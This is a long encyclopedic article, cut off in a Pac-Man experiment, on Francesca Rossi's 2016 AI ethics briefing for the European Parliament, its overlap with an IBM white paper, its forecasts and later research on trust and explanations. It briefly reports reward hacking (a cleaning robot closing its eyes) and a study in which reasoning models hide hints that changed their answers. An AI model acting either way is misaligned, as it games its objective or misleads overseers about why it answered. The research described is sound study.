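# Francesca Rossi's 2016 briefing on artificial intelligence for the European Parliament

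## Who wrote the briefing, for whom, and from what sources

*Artificial Intelligence: Potential Benefits and Ethical Considerations* is a seven-page briefing that the computer scientist Francesca Rossi wrote for members of the European Parliament who were preparing recommendations for a European law on robots. The Parliament published it in October 2016 under the reference PE 571.380. At the time, Rossi worked for both the University of Padova in Italy and IBM Research. She described what AI systems could do, argued that society would benefit only if people could trust the systems and the systems acted on human values, and advised on how far the law should go.

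Francesca Rossi wrote the briefing in 2016, when the European Union had no general law on AI and legislators were still deciding whether AI needed its own rules. In April of that year, the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data and has applied since 2018. The AI Act followed in 2024.

### Rossi's career to 2016

Rossi studied computer science at the University of Pisa, earned her doctorate there in 1993 and taught there until 1998. She then moved to Padova, where she became a full professor in 2001. In 2015 she joined IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York and kept her professorship in Italy.

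Rossi's field was constraints and preferences. In constraint programming, a programmer describes a problem as a set of variables, the values each variable can take, and the combinations that the rules allow. In a hospital rota, for example, the variables are the shifts, the values are the nurses, and one constraint might be that nobody works two nights in a row. The computer then searches for a rota that breaks no constraint. Preferences, such as a nurse's wish to have Sundays off, can go unmet, but a good rota satisfies as many as it can. When people's preferences conflict, the program also needs a fair way to combine them, so the field overlaps with social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions. Rossi co-wrote a textbook on that overlap, *A Short Introduction to Preferences*, in 2011.

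This work is closely related to the ethics of machines, because a rule that a machine must never break resembles a constraint, and a choice among permitted actions resembles a preference. By 2015 Rossi was giving public talks on ethical AI. She had just finished a term as president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings, and had joined the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In January 2015 the institute had urged researchers, in an open letter titled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", to make AI systems safe and useful to society as well as more capable. Rossi signed the letter, and the Parliament mentioned her signature when it announced her as a speaker.

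### The commission and the workshop

Policy Department C, the Parliament's unit for citizens' rights and constitutional affairs, commissioned the briefing. The Parliament's policy departments write papers for its committees or order them from outside experts. Nevejans's *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a companion study with the neighbouring reference number, opens with the department's usual terms, under which policy departments provide "independent expertise" and the author's opinions do not necessarily reflect the Parliament's official position. Rossi's recommendations are therefore advice to the Parliament and should not be cited as the Parliament's own. The library catalogue European Sources Online lists the briefing under the European Parliamentary Research Service, but the document itself carries the name of Policy Department C.

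Rossi wrote the briefing for a workshop that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee planned to hold with members of national parliaments in Brussels on the afternoon of 17 October 2016. The draft programme, the European Parliament's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), has three sessions. The first was to last 55 minutes, and its title ended with the question "Will artificial intelligence bring in utopia or destruction?" It was to open with a keynote on AI as a threat to human development, for which the organisers had not yet confirmed a speaker. Rossi would then speak on "Maximising the potential of Artificial Intelligence to bring benefits to humanity", followed by Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London and another signatory of the open letter, on common regulation and values.

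An earlier draft programme from the European Parliament already had one slot for the threat of AI and one for "beneficial" AI, but named no speaker for either. The organisers had therefore decided on a speech in favour of AI before they chose Rossi, and that assignment may partly explain the hopeful tone of her briefing.

In the second session, Mady Delvaux, the member responsible for the committee's draft report on robots, was to present it, and Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer who wrote the companion study, was to comment. The third session was for national parliaments. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a member of the French parliament, was to describe a forthcoming report on AI and human rights for the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, and three colleagues from other parliaments were to respond to Delvaux's draft. Both versions of the programme are incomplete plans and do not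 show who spoke on the day. Because Rossi's talk is unconfirmed, her written text is a more reliable guide to what she wanted to tell legislators.

Before the draft report, the Legal Affairs Committee had set up a working group on robots and AI on 20 January 2015, with members from its own ranks and from the committees on industry, the internal market and employment, according to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* page describes the group's task as bringing members together with academic experts and paving the way for drafting civil law rules. The group's last listed meeting was on 27 September 2016, just under three weeks before the workshop.

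The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so Delvaux's draft of 31 May 2016 asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. According to Nevejans's summary, the draft called for legislation on the legal questions that robotics and AI would foreseeably raise over the next 10 to 15 years, with an update if robots became more autonomous than anyone could then predict. It sought a common European definition of "smart autonomous robots" and proposed a Charter on Robotics with ethical principles. It also warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity, and stressed that people must keep control of what they build. The draft held that European industry could benefit from a coherent approach to regulation, with clear and predictable conditions for business.

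Nevejans went through this draft point by point and objected to several points, including the idea of giving robots a legal personality. The draft's definition of a smart robot required a physical body, and its hardest legal problem was who pays when such a machine causes damage. Rossi, however, wrote about AI in general, and much of her ethical discussion concerns software that has no body and advises doctors, bankers and other professionals.

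### The argument in outline

Rossi begins by surveying what the term "AI" covers, what systems can already do and what benefits they could bring. She argues that these benefits depend on trust, which requires five practices: alignment with social norms and values, algorithmic responsibility, compliance with law and policy, integrity of data and systems, and protection of privacy. She says AI systems should be able to explain their results to users, and developers should look for bias in both data and algorithms. She also wants the systems to act on values that match human ones, and proposes an "ethics module", a part of the system that holds the principles it must follow. She warns legislators against regulating too little or too much, and describes what the GDPR will require. She also lists IBM's own work on AI ethics.

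### The IBM white paper

Much of the middle of this argument had appeared a month earlier, in September 2016, in Guruduth Banavar's *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, an IBM white paper setting out the company's position. Banavar was a vice president of IBM Research, where Rossi worked, and its chief science officer for "cognitive computing", IBM's name at the time for its AI business.

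The two texts match almost word for word in six places.

- **Trust.** Banavar writes that people will have to trust AI before society can gain from it, and that they learn to do so through repeated experience, as they learned that a cash machine will register a deposit. He then names the same five practices as Rossi, in the same order.
- **Explanation.** Algorithms should be "as transparent, or at least interpretable, as possible". Banavar recommends that every AI system include an "explanation-based collateral system", a component beside the main system that explains its outputs.
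- **Bias.** It can enter through the training data or through the algorithms. Developers can manage it, in Banavar's view, and AI can even help to remove biases from human decisions.
- **Values.** AI systems should act on values aligned with those of humans, or people will not accept them and will work badly with them. Which values, and how to build them in, is "not yet clear".
- **The ethics module.** Every AI system will need one, and a common software interface, an "ethics API", would let developers adapt it to each profession.
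- **IBM's efforts.** The company lists an internal Cognitive Ethics Board, a training curriculum for staff, a research programme on ethics and society, its part in scientific and government events, and regular meetings with academics, policymakers and campaigners.

Both texts use the terms "explanation-based collateral system" and "ethics API", neither of which was standard in computer science. The terms appear in passages with nearly the same wording, which leaves no real doubt that one text drew on the other or that both drew on a common draft. The shared topics alone would prove little, since any two people writing about AI ethics in the same year will mention trust and bias.

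Banavar also explains in the white paper why so much of this shared material concerns software that helps professionals. He writes that IBM is guided by the term "augmented intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", meaning systems that improve and extend human expertise. He sees "little commercial or societal imperative" for systems that try to replicate human intelligence. In his account, machines contribute data analysis and procedural logic, while people contribute value judgment and empathy. The term suited IBM, which sold decision support to hospitals and banks and wanted to calm public fears about AI. An ethics module built from the existing codes of doctors and bankers makes most sense for decision-support products.

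### What Rossi left out and what she added

The briefing lacks several parts of the white paper. One is a section on business intent, in which Banavar asks companies to define an AI system's purpose, and check that it is ethically acceptable, before development begins. He suggests three practices: an assessment by an ethics advisor, extensive field tests for ethical problems before wide release, and a permanent channel for users to report such problems after release. In another missing section, on robustness, he says developers should verify that a system does the task they designed it for and validate that it has no unwanted behaviour. People should oversee this work for as long as the system is in use, because new behaviour can emerge when a system combines data from previously separate sources. Legislators could have turned these passages into legal duties more easily than anything else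 in the white paper, and the passages would have been useful to a committee drafting recommendations for a law.

The briefing also omits a passage on two ways of giving machines values and Banavar's remarks on artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with all human abilities. He calls that an "extremely ambitious goal" and says the science behind it is at a very early stage. Rossi's omission of these remarks is harder to understand, given the title of the session at which she was to speak and the fear in Delvaux's draft that AI might overtake human intellect. The remarks could have served as a short answer from IBM to that fear.

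Rossi added the opening survey of AI and the passage on regulation. That passage changes the balance of the argument. Banavar asks companies to comply with existing law and gives regulators a share of the responsibility for AI, but he concludes that the risks are manageable and that "the far greater risk" would be to stifle the technology. Rossi repeats the worry about stifling AI but also warns that too little regulation would do harm.

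Rossi drew part of what she wrote about law from a source outside IBM. In the summer of 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two scientists at Oxford, circulated a paper called *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. According to their abstract, the GDPR would take effect across the EU in 2018, restrict automated decisions that "significantly affect" people, and create a "right to explanation", by which a person could ask how an algorithm had reached a decision about them. Rossi's sentences on the GDPR follow this abstract closely. The Parliament had adopted the regulation six months before the briefing, and lawyers would soon dispute Goodman and Flaxman's interpretation of it.

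### Whose text it was

IBM had published these positions before the Parliament published the briefing, so a large part of what Rossi told legislators about trust and values was company policy. The order of publication does not show who drafted the shared passages. Only Banavar is named on the white paper, but Rossi had been at IBM Research since 2015, and the passages on values, which refer to theories of ethics and to machines that learn from human behaviour, are close to her own interests. She may have written them for Banavar and then reused them. It is equally possible that she took them from him, or that both borrowed from a text written by several people at IBM. The survey of AI and the advice on regulation are safer evidence of Rossi's own choices, since they have no counterpart in the white paper.

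Rossi did not hide her employer. The draft programme listed her as a member of IBM Research, and any reader of the briefing could have seen from its list of IBM's efforts that the company had a stake in the subject. But readers could not have known from that list alone that the recommendations around it were also IBM's. Policy Department C promised committees "independent expertise", which here can only have meant independence from the Parliament, since the committee was taking advice from an IBM employee on how much freedom to leave to companies that build AI, including IBM.

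## What the briefing said AI could do, and the record since

Rossi defines artificial intelligence as the ability of a computer program to carry out tasks, or kinds of reasoning, that people usually associate with human intelligence. She objects to her own definition because people tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a program can do it, so what counts as AI changes whenever the field succeeds. Writers on the history of computing call this the "AI effect". For example, in 1968 three researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published a method for finding the shortest path between two points, which grew out of work on an early mobile robot. It counted as AI research then, but few drivers today would call their phone's directions intelligent.

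Rossi's everyday examples include route finding and programs that approve card payments, translate text and search the web. Legislators already relied on all of these in 2016, whether or not they called them AI. She attributes the field's progress to greater computing power and more data, an explanation that has held up well. Neural networks date from the 1950s, but they became good at recognising photographs only around 2012, when researchers in Toronto used graphics chips to train one on 1.2 million labelled images. The language models that came after the briefing needed far more computing power and data.

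### Driverless cars and road deaths

Rossi forecast that self-driving cars would save about half of the lives lost on the roads, a toll she put at 40,000 a year in the United States. The actual toll in 2016 was slightly lower, at 37,806, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The same report estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. The latest count is 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

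The toll has barely changed since the briefing, and driverless cars are too few to have affected it. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has the largest US fleet and runs a taxi service in several cities. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Americans drove about 12,000 times that distance in 2025 alone.

The evidence on crashes is encouraging about whether the cars would save lives if they were common. The best independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 crash records that companies had filed with the government between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped those in which the automation was off, the car was not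 on a public road or there was no real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

They needed that last step because companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, while human drivers often fail to report even crashes that cause injuries. Only 22% of the incidents passed. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% lower than for human drivers in the same areas and years, and the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. The judgement about reporting is subjective, but IIHS does not run a fleet and has less reason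 than Waymo to favour a particular answer.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for such a comparison, so the study cannot show how often other companies' cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. Its results fit earlier findings that driverless cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at intersections and crashes that involve no other vehicle, but the method cannot measure crash rates.

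Waymo's own figures are newer and more favourable. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out at about three crashes where it expected 58. Those are large enough numbers to support a conclusion about serious injuries. For deaths alone, the arithmetic is much less helpful:

- At the 2025 national rate, human drivers covering 271.3 million miles would be expected to cause about three deaths (271.3 × 1.10 ÷ 100 = 2.98).
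- If Rossi's forecast were exactly right, the expected number would be about one and a half.

Chance can easily produce a difference of one or two deaths. The fleet's record includes at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025, was thrown into the path of another car and died. If driverless cars were as deadly as human drivers, a fleet of this size would have a one in five chance of recording no more than one death. Any further death would weaken the evidence that driverless cars are less deadly.

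The expected figure of three deaths is rough. The national rate includes country roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. The national rate also counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Human drivers would therefore probably have been involved in more than three deaths if counted the way a fleet is. Waymo advises against using a national average and acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

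Legislators could have learned of this difficulty before the workshop. Earlier in 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. They also gave a formula for the distance needed to show an improvement:

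n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − r))²

Here n is the number of miles, h is the human death rate per mile and r is the fleet's true rate. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, the formula gives about 11 billion miles. For one that halves the death rate, as Rossi forecast, it gives about 1.1 billion, or four times Waymo's total. That figure is optimistic, because the formula is an approximation that works poorly when so few deaths are expected. At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, roughly 17 million miles a month, reaching 1.1 billion miles would take about four more years.

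Adding up miles over so many years is a problem because, as Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, any software update or change in road conditions may make earlier experience a poor guide to the current car. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse.

A small driverless fleet among human drivers also cannot avoid every crash, however well it drives. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Most of Waymo's own mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place. In one case, a car that was not cleared for motorways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a lane, and two vehicles collided as one tried to get round it. Some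 of these crashes would probably not happen if most cars were driverless.

### Watson in medicine

Rossi expected Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to assist doctors. Watson had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then adapted the technology for hospitals. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained the best-known medical version, Watson for Oncology, to recommend treatments from a patient's records.

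The results were mixed at best. In a 2018 study in *Annals of Oncology*, Somashekhar and colleagues found that Watson's advice agreed with the decisions of a panel of doctors in Bangalore for 93% of 638 patients with breast cancer. Agreement is a weak test because it cannot show that patients did better or that the doctors needed the advice. In the same year, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, Watson had made "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations because it was trained on a small number of invented cases. The hospital said that the errors had come up in testing and had not affected real patients.

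A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas ended without a product in clinical use. University of Texas auditors put spending on the project at $62 million. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics part of its health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed it Merative.

In March 2016 IBM announced a European centre for Watson Health in Milan, on the site of the 2015 world's fair, and said it expected to invest up to $150 million over several years. IBM has since sold most of the Watson Health business, and the site now houses Human Technopole, a life sciences institute with public funding.

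The broader forecast, that AI would help doctors, has held up much better than Watson for Oncology. In 2025 Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on a randomised Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than those who worked in the usual way, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The software did one narrow job and the researchers tested it against ordinary practice, whereas Watson for Oncology had gone on sale without a comparable test.

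### People and devices online

Rossi also forecast that five billion people and 50 billion devices would be online by 2020. The forecast for people was nearly right. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that there were 4.9 billion internet users in 2021 and about six billion in 2025.

The second was more than double the actual number. The market research firm IoT Analytics counted 21.7 billion connected devices at the end of 2020. About ten billion were phones, computers and similar equipment, and the rest were devices such as meters, cars and household appliances. The firm's 2025 estimate for that latter group was about 21 billion, so the total was probably still well short of 50 billion five years after Rossi's date.

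### Robots, pictures and theorems

To show the limits of AI in 2016, Rossi wrote that robots could not handle objects as well as a six-year-old child and that labelling images was still hard. The second claim was already out of date for one standard test, in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In December 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 3.6% on it, against about 5% for a trained person. Describing an unfamiliar scene in words was much harder then, but general-purpose models now do it routinely.

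Robots have improved more slowly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and reported that a humanoid robot running the company's models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That trial covered one kind of work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested a wider range, having language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither test included children, but a six-year-old can pick up almost any small object on the first try, tie a knot and open an unfamiliar box. Rossi's comparison probably still holds for handling objects in general, though no longer for some factory jobs.

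Her example of human intelligence was creating a mathematical theorem. Machines could already do this to some extent in 2016. A program at Argonne National Laboratory had proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, 20 years earlier. By late 2026 the example no longer separated people from machines. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's AI research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about a body of data cannot, for most random inputs, use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, wrote that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts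 had understood it.

People had stated the conjecture and the machine proved it, so a reader could say that the creative part was still human. Rossi predicted this kind of reply when she objected to her own definition.

### Judging a forecast after the event

Results of this kind can show whether a forecast came true, but not whether it was reasonable, which depends on what its author could have known in October 2016. A forecaster can reason carefully and still be wrong, or be right by luck.

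The figure of 50 billion devices fails on both counts. It came from industry forecasts made in 2010 and 2011, and the companies and analysts behind them had since lowered their estimates. Rossi could have checked the figure, because two months before the briefing the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* called the forecast outdated in the headline of an article by Amy Nordrum.

Her forecast about road deaths was easier to defend. Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%, none of which affects a computer. These factors overlap and do not always cause the crash, but they make it plausible that self-driving cars could cut deaths by around half. No driving record could have confirmed this, since Google's cars had driven only 1.3 million miles autonomously by 2015. Rossi's forecast was an informed guess, and legislators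 should have been told how uncertain it was.

The worst news about Watson, in the Texas audit and the STAT report, came after the briefing. But IBM had little published evidence in 2016 that the system improved anyone's treatment.

### What the overview left out

Rossi's survey describes systems that each do one job, usually with a person making the final decision. It does not discuss general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The AI Act later set separate rules for these models. The omission is understandable because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and few people in 2016 expected one model to do so much.

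It is harder to excuse that she did not discuss systems that act alone or people who use AI to do harm. In August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in Las Vegas in which programs found and repaired security flaws, and attacked one another's systems, without human help. Programs like these would also be useful to criminals.

Researchers had also begun to treat loss of control as a practical engineering problem. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes how a system can pursue its assigned goal in a way its designers did not want. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Legislators could have understood that example easily, and it was relevant to a session whose title included the question of whether AI would bring "destruction".

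Rossi must have known about the subject, since she advised the Future of Life Institute, which was funding research on it. She may have left it out because she was assigned to speak about benefits, but a legislator who read only her paper would not have learned that some of her colleagues took the danger seriously.

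## Trust and human values: the proposals and the experiments that test them

Rossi's case for ethical AI, which the IBM white paper also makes, rests on four claims. Society will gain from AI only if people trust it. People come to trust a machine through repeated experience, as they did with cash machines. Trust also needs accountability, meaning that someone can find out why a system produced a result and can answer for it. Accountability needs explanations people can understand.

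The five practices are meant to earn that trust. Alignment with social norms and values means a system acts in ways its users would accept. Algorithmic responsibility covers explaining results and looking for bias. Integrity covers protecting against problems ranging from incomplete records to deliberate attacks. The other two practices are complying with the law and protecting privacy.

The explanations would come from the collateral system, the component beside the main one. Banavar wrote that such components already existed in health care, finance and law, where compliance software displays the paths to a decision and the risks of each. If a bank's program declined a loan, for example, the collateral system might show the loan officer that two missed payments weighed most heavily. The officer could then check the payment record and overrule the program if the record was wrong. This works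 only if the explanation is true and the officer uses it to catch mistakes, and researchers have since tested both conditions.

### Use without trust

Some people use AI regularly without being willing to trust it, although the claim that benefits require trust suggests that they would hold back until they did. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

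A single survey cannot establish whether trust or use came first, but later polls suggest that use does not depend on rising trust. In *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026), Research World reports that global adoption rose from 62% to 74% in a year, based on nearly 40,000 interviews in 44 countries. In *AI Trust Report 2026*, Laughlin (2026) used regular surveys by the polling firm Morning Consult and found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened, while reported use kept rising. The polls had different respondents and questions, so they are only loosely comparable.

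Rossi could reply that using AI is not the same as benefiting from it. Gillespie and colleagues' figures partly support that reply, since 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. But these people relied on AI too readily, and more trust would not have helped them. Banavar wrote of "the right level of trust", which is a better goal than more trust.

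### Whether a machine can be trusted

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, rejected the goal in a 2018 essay, *No One Should Trust AI*. She argued that trust is a relationship between peers, who can make promises and take the blame for breaking them, and that software can do neither. She also warned that talk of trusting AI helps companies avoid responsibility for products they designed and sold.

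The usual reply is that "trusting AI" is shorthand for trusting the people and institutions behind it. For example, a customer whose deposit goes missing in a cash machine complains to the bank, and would probably not use the machine without confidence that the bank would correct the error. Banavar's definition, that "we trust things that behave as we expect them to", describes reliability but omits this trust in the bank.

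The reply puts responsibility back on people, which is most of what Bryson wanted. If trust in institutions is what matters, surveys should measure that. Gallup (2026) asked Americans whether they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and 27% said "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. By that measure, the companies that promised in 2016 to earn trust have not yet done so in the United States.

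### What people learn from experience

People learn well from using a cash machine because they can check the balance and find any errors. Much AI advice lacks that feedback. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, from Rutgers University, describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Among daily users of AI, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, against 59% of all respondents. Yet daily users judged 12 statements about AI correctly only 49% of the time, against 48% for all respondents. People who already feel confident may use AI more, but the daily users had no visible advantage in knowledge.

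People can also come to trust a system too quickly. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers invented the suggestions, and hospitals would probably soon stop using a real product that made so many errors. Even so, trained specialists often gave up a correct reading for a wrong one from a system they had barely used.

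### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Rossi expected explanations to prevent this kind of mistake. The broadest evidence is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on tasks in which people sorted cases into categories. Among 7,706 participants, those who saw an explanation with the AI's advice did very slightly better than those who saw the advice alone, by 0.09 of a standard deviation. When Haag removed the studies with a high risk of bias, the difference fell to 0.07 and chance could explain it. Haag measured overall accuracy, which does not show separately how people responded to right and wrong advice.

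Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated the two. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 online listings were reasonable. Three car experts had already determined the correct answers. A language model gave advice on every listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that this advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the model's reasons.

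Explanations made people more willing to accept good advice. Participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be chance. The overall gain was therefore about 2.9 percentage points:

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9

The gain from explanations depended on the advice being mostly right. If the model had been right only a quarter of the time and people had reacted in the same way, explanations would have left them slightly worse off. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every suggestion, but the best of the four groups reached only 66.9%. The participants were amateurs paid a fixed amount, and a loan officer whose job depends on the answer might examine the advice more carefully.

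Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. Mishra and colleagues expected a disagreement between the two to serve as a warning, but people who saw the separate verdicts followed the overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the other participants. More detail about a decision can evidently make it more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. Similarly, in the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed AI predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none.

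Some evidence also supports Rossi. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, defined as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. That combined score could have risen just because clinicians accepted more recommendations, as happened with the used cars. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) offers stronger evidence. Its participants rated a chatbot's claims about a dataset, and they judged false claims less accurate when each claim cited the analysis steps behind it than when it had no explanation. People could check those citations, whereas a paragraph of reasons mainly encourages agreement. A collateral system like the one Rossi proposed would therefore probably do more good by linking to the evidence than by describing it.

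### Whether the explanation is true

Language models raise a problem that Rossi did not foresee, because the same system often writes both the answer and the reasons for it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models received 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then had another language model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

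It did so in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was only 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The exact figures vary with the method and the study. A second method of judging gave 82.6% overall, and one model that scored 74.8% had scored 39% in earlier research with less explicit hints. Under both methods, the reasoning still omitted something that had changed the answer in many cases.

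In a rough keyword count, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the answers would have learned far less about it. A loan officer using such a system might get a sensible explanation that cites missed payments when something else had decided the case.

### Bias

Rossi's claim that AI can help to remove bias from human decisions has some support. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues calculated from New York bail records that an algorithm could have reduced crime by released defendants without jailing more people, while also narrowing racial disparities. But this was a simulation in which no judge worked with the algorithm. Wilson and colleagues tested people and AI together in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), which asked 528 participants to choose between job applicants. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants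 chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the researchers made the AI favour one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Developers must therefore remove the bias before release, because the person making the final decision may not notice it.

### The ethics module and the ethics API

Explanations help people judge a system's advice after it is given. Rossi also wanted the system to base its advice on human values, which researchers call value alignment. The ethics module was meant to provide this. It would be built around a profession's existing code of ethics, and developers would use the ethics API to adapt it for different professions.

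Neither Rossi nor Banavar gives a detailed example, but an adviser on cancer treatment could work as follows.

1. The main system estimates a patient's chances under three treatments and ranks intensive chemotherapy first.
2. The ethics module contains a rule against recommending treatment that the patient has refused. This patient has refused to spend more weeks in hospital, so the module removes the chemotherapy.
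3. A weaker principle favours the less burdensome option when the chances are similar, and the module moves tablets ahead of surgery.
4. The doctor sees the new ranking, with a note of the rule that removed the first choice.
5. Over the next year, doctors often reject surgery for frail patients, and the module gives more weight to the burden of treatment.

In Rossi's field, the rule about refusal is called a constraint and the principle about burden a preference. A bank could use the same API to load different principles, such as a rule against recommending an investment for the higher commission it pays the adviser.

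Banavar describes two ways to get values into the module, which Rossi left out. In the top-down approach, programmers write the values as rigid rules. Banavar says this gives tight control but copes badly with uncertainty. A rule about refusing treatment, for instance, gives no clear answer when a patient with dementia refuses it on Monday and asks for it on Tuesday. In the bottom-up approach, the system learns by watching people, for example through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain what people do. Such a system can misread the behaviour or learn from unrepresentative data.

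Banavar recommends combining written rules with observation of human behaviour, which would be used to adjust the rules. This seems sensible for the weight given to frailty, but it is risky for other things that doctors do. If they routinely underestimated the pain of some patients, the module would learn to do the same and would treat it as good practice. Banavar does not specify which rules should never be adjusted or who must approve a change, and a hospital would need to know both before installing the module.

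### The Pac-Man experiment

Rossi's own group soon tried a version of this combination in the video game Pac-Man. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, which Rossi and eight other researchers carried out. The player steers a character through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. After the character eats a special capsule, the ghosts become "scared" for a short time and the player can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers treated eating ghosts as forbidden, but did not state this rule to the agent learning to play.

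The agent learned two policies, or ways of choosing a move. It learned a score-seeking policy by playing the ordinary game, and this policy averaged about 1,676 points over 100 games. It learned a constrained policy from 100 demonstrations by a player that avoided ghosts, using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a heavy penalty for eating a ghost. The constrained policy averaged about 1,269 points, close to the maximum of 1,370 possible without eating ghosts, and ate only three ghosts in 100 games.

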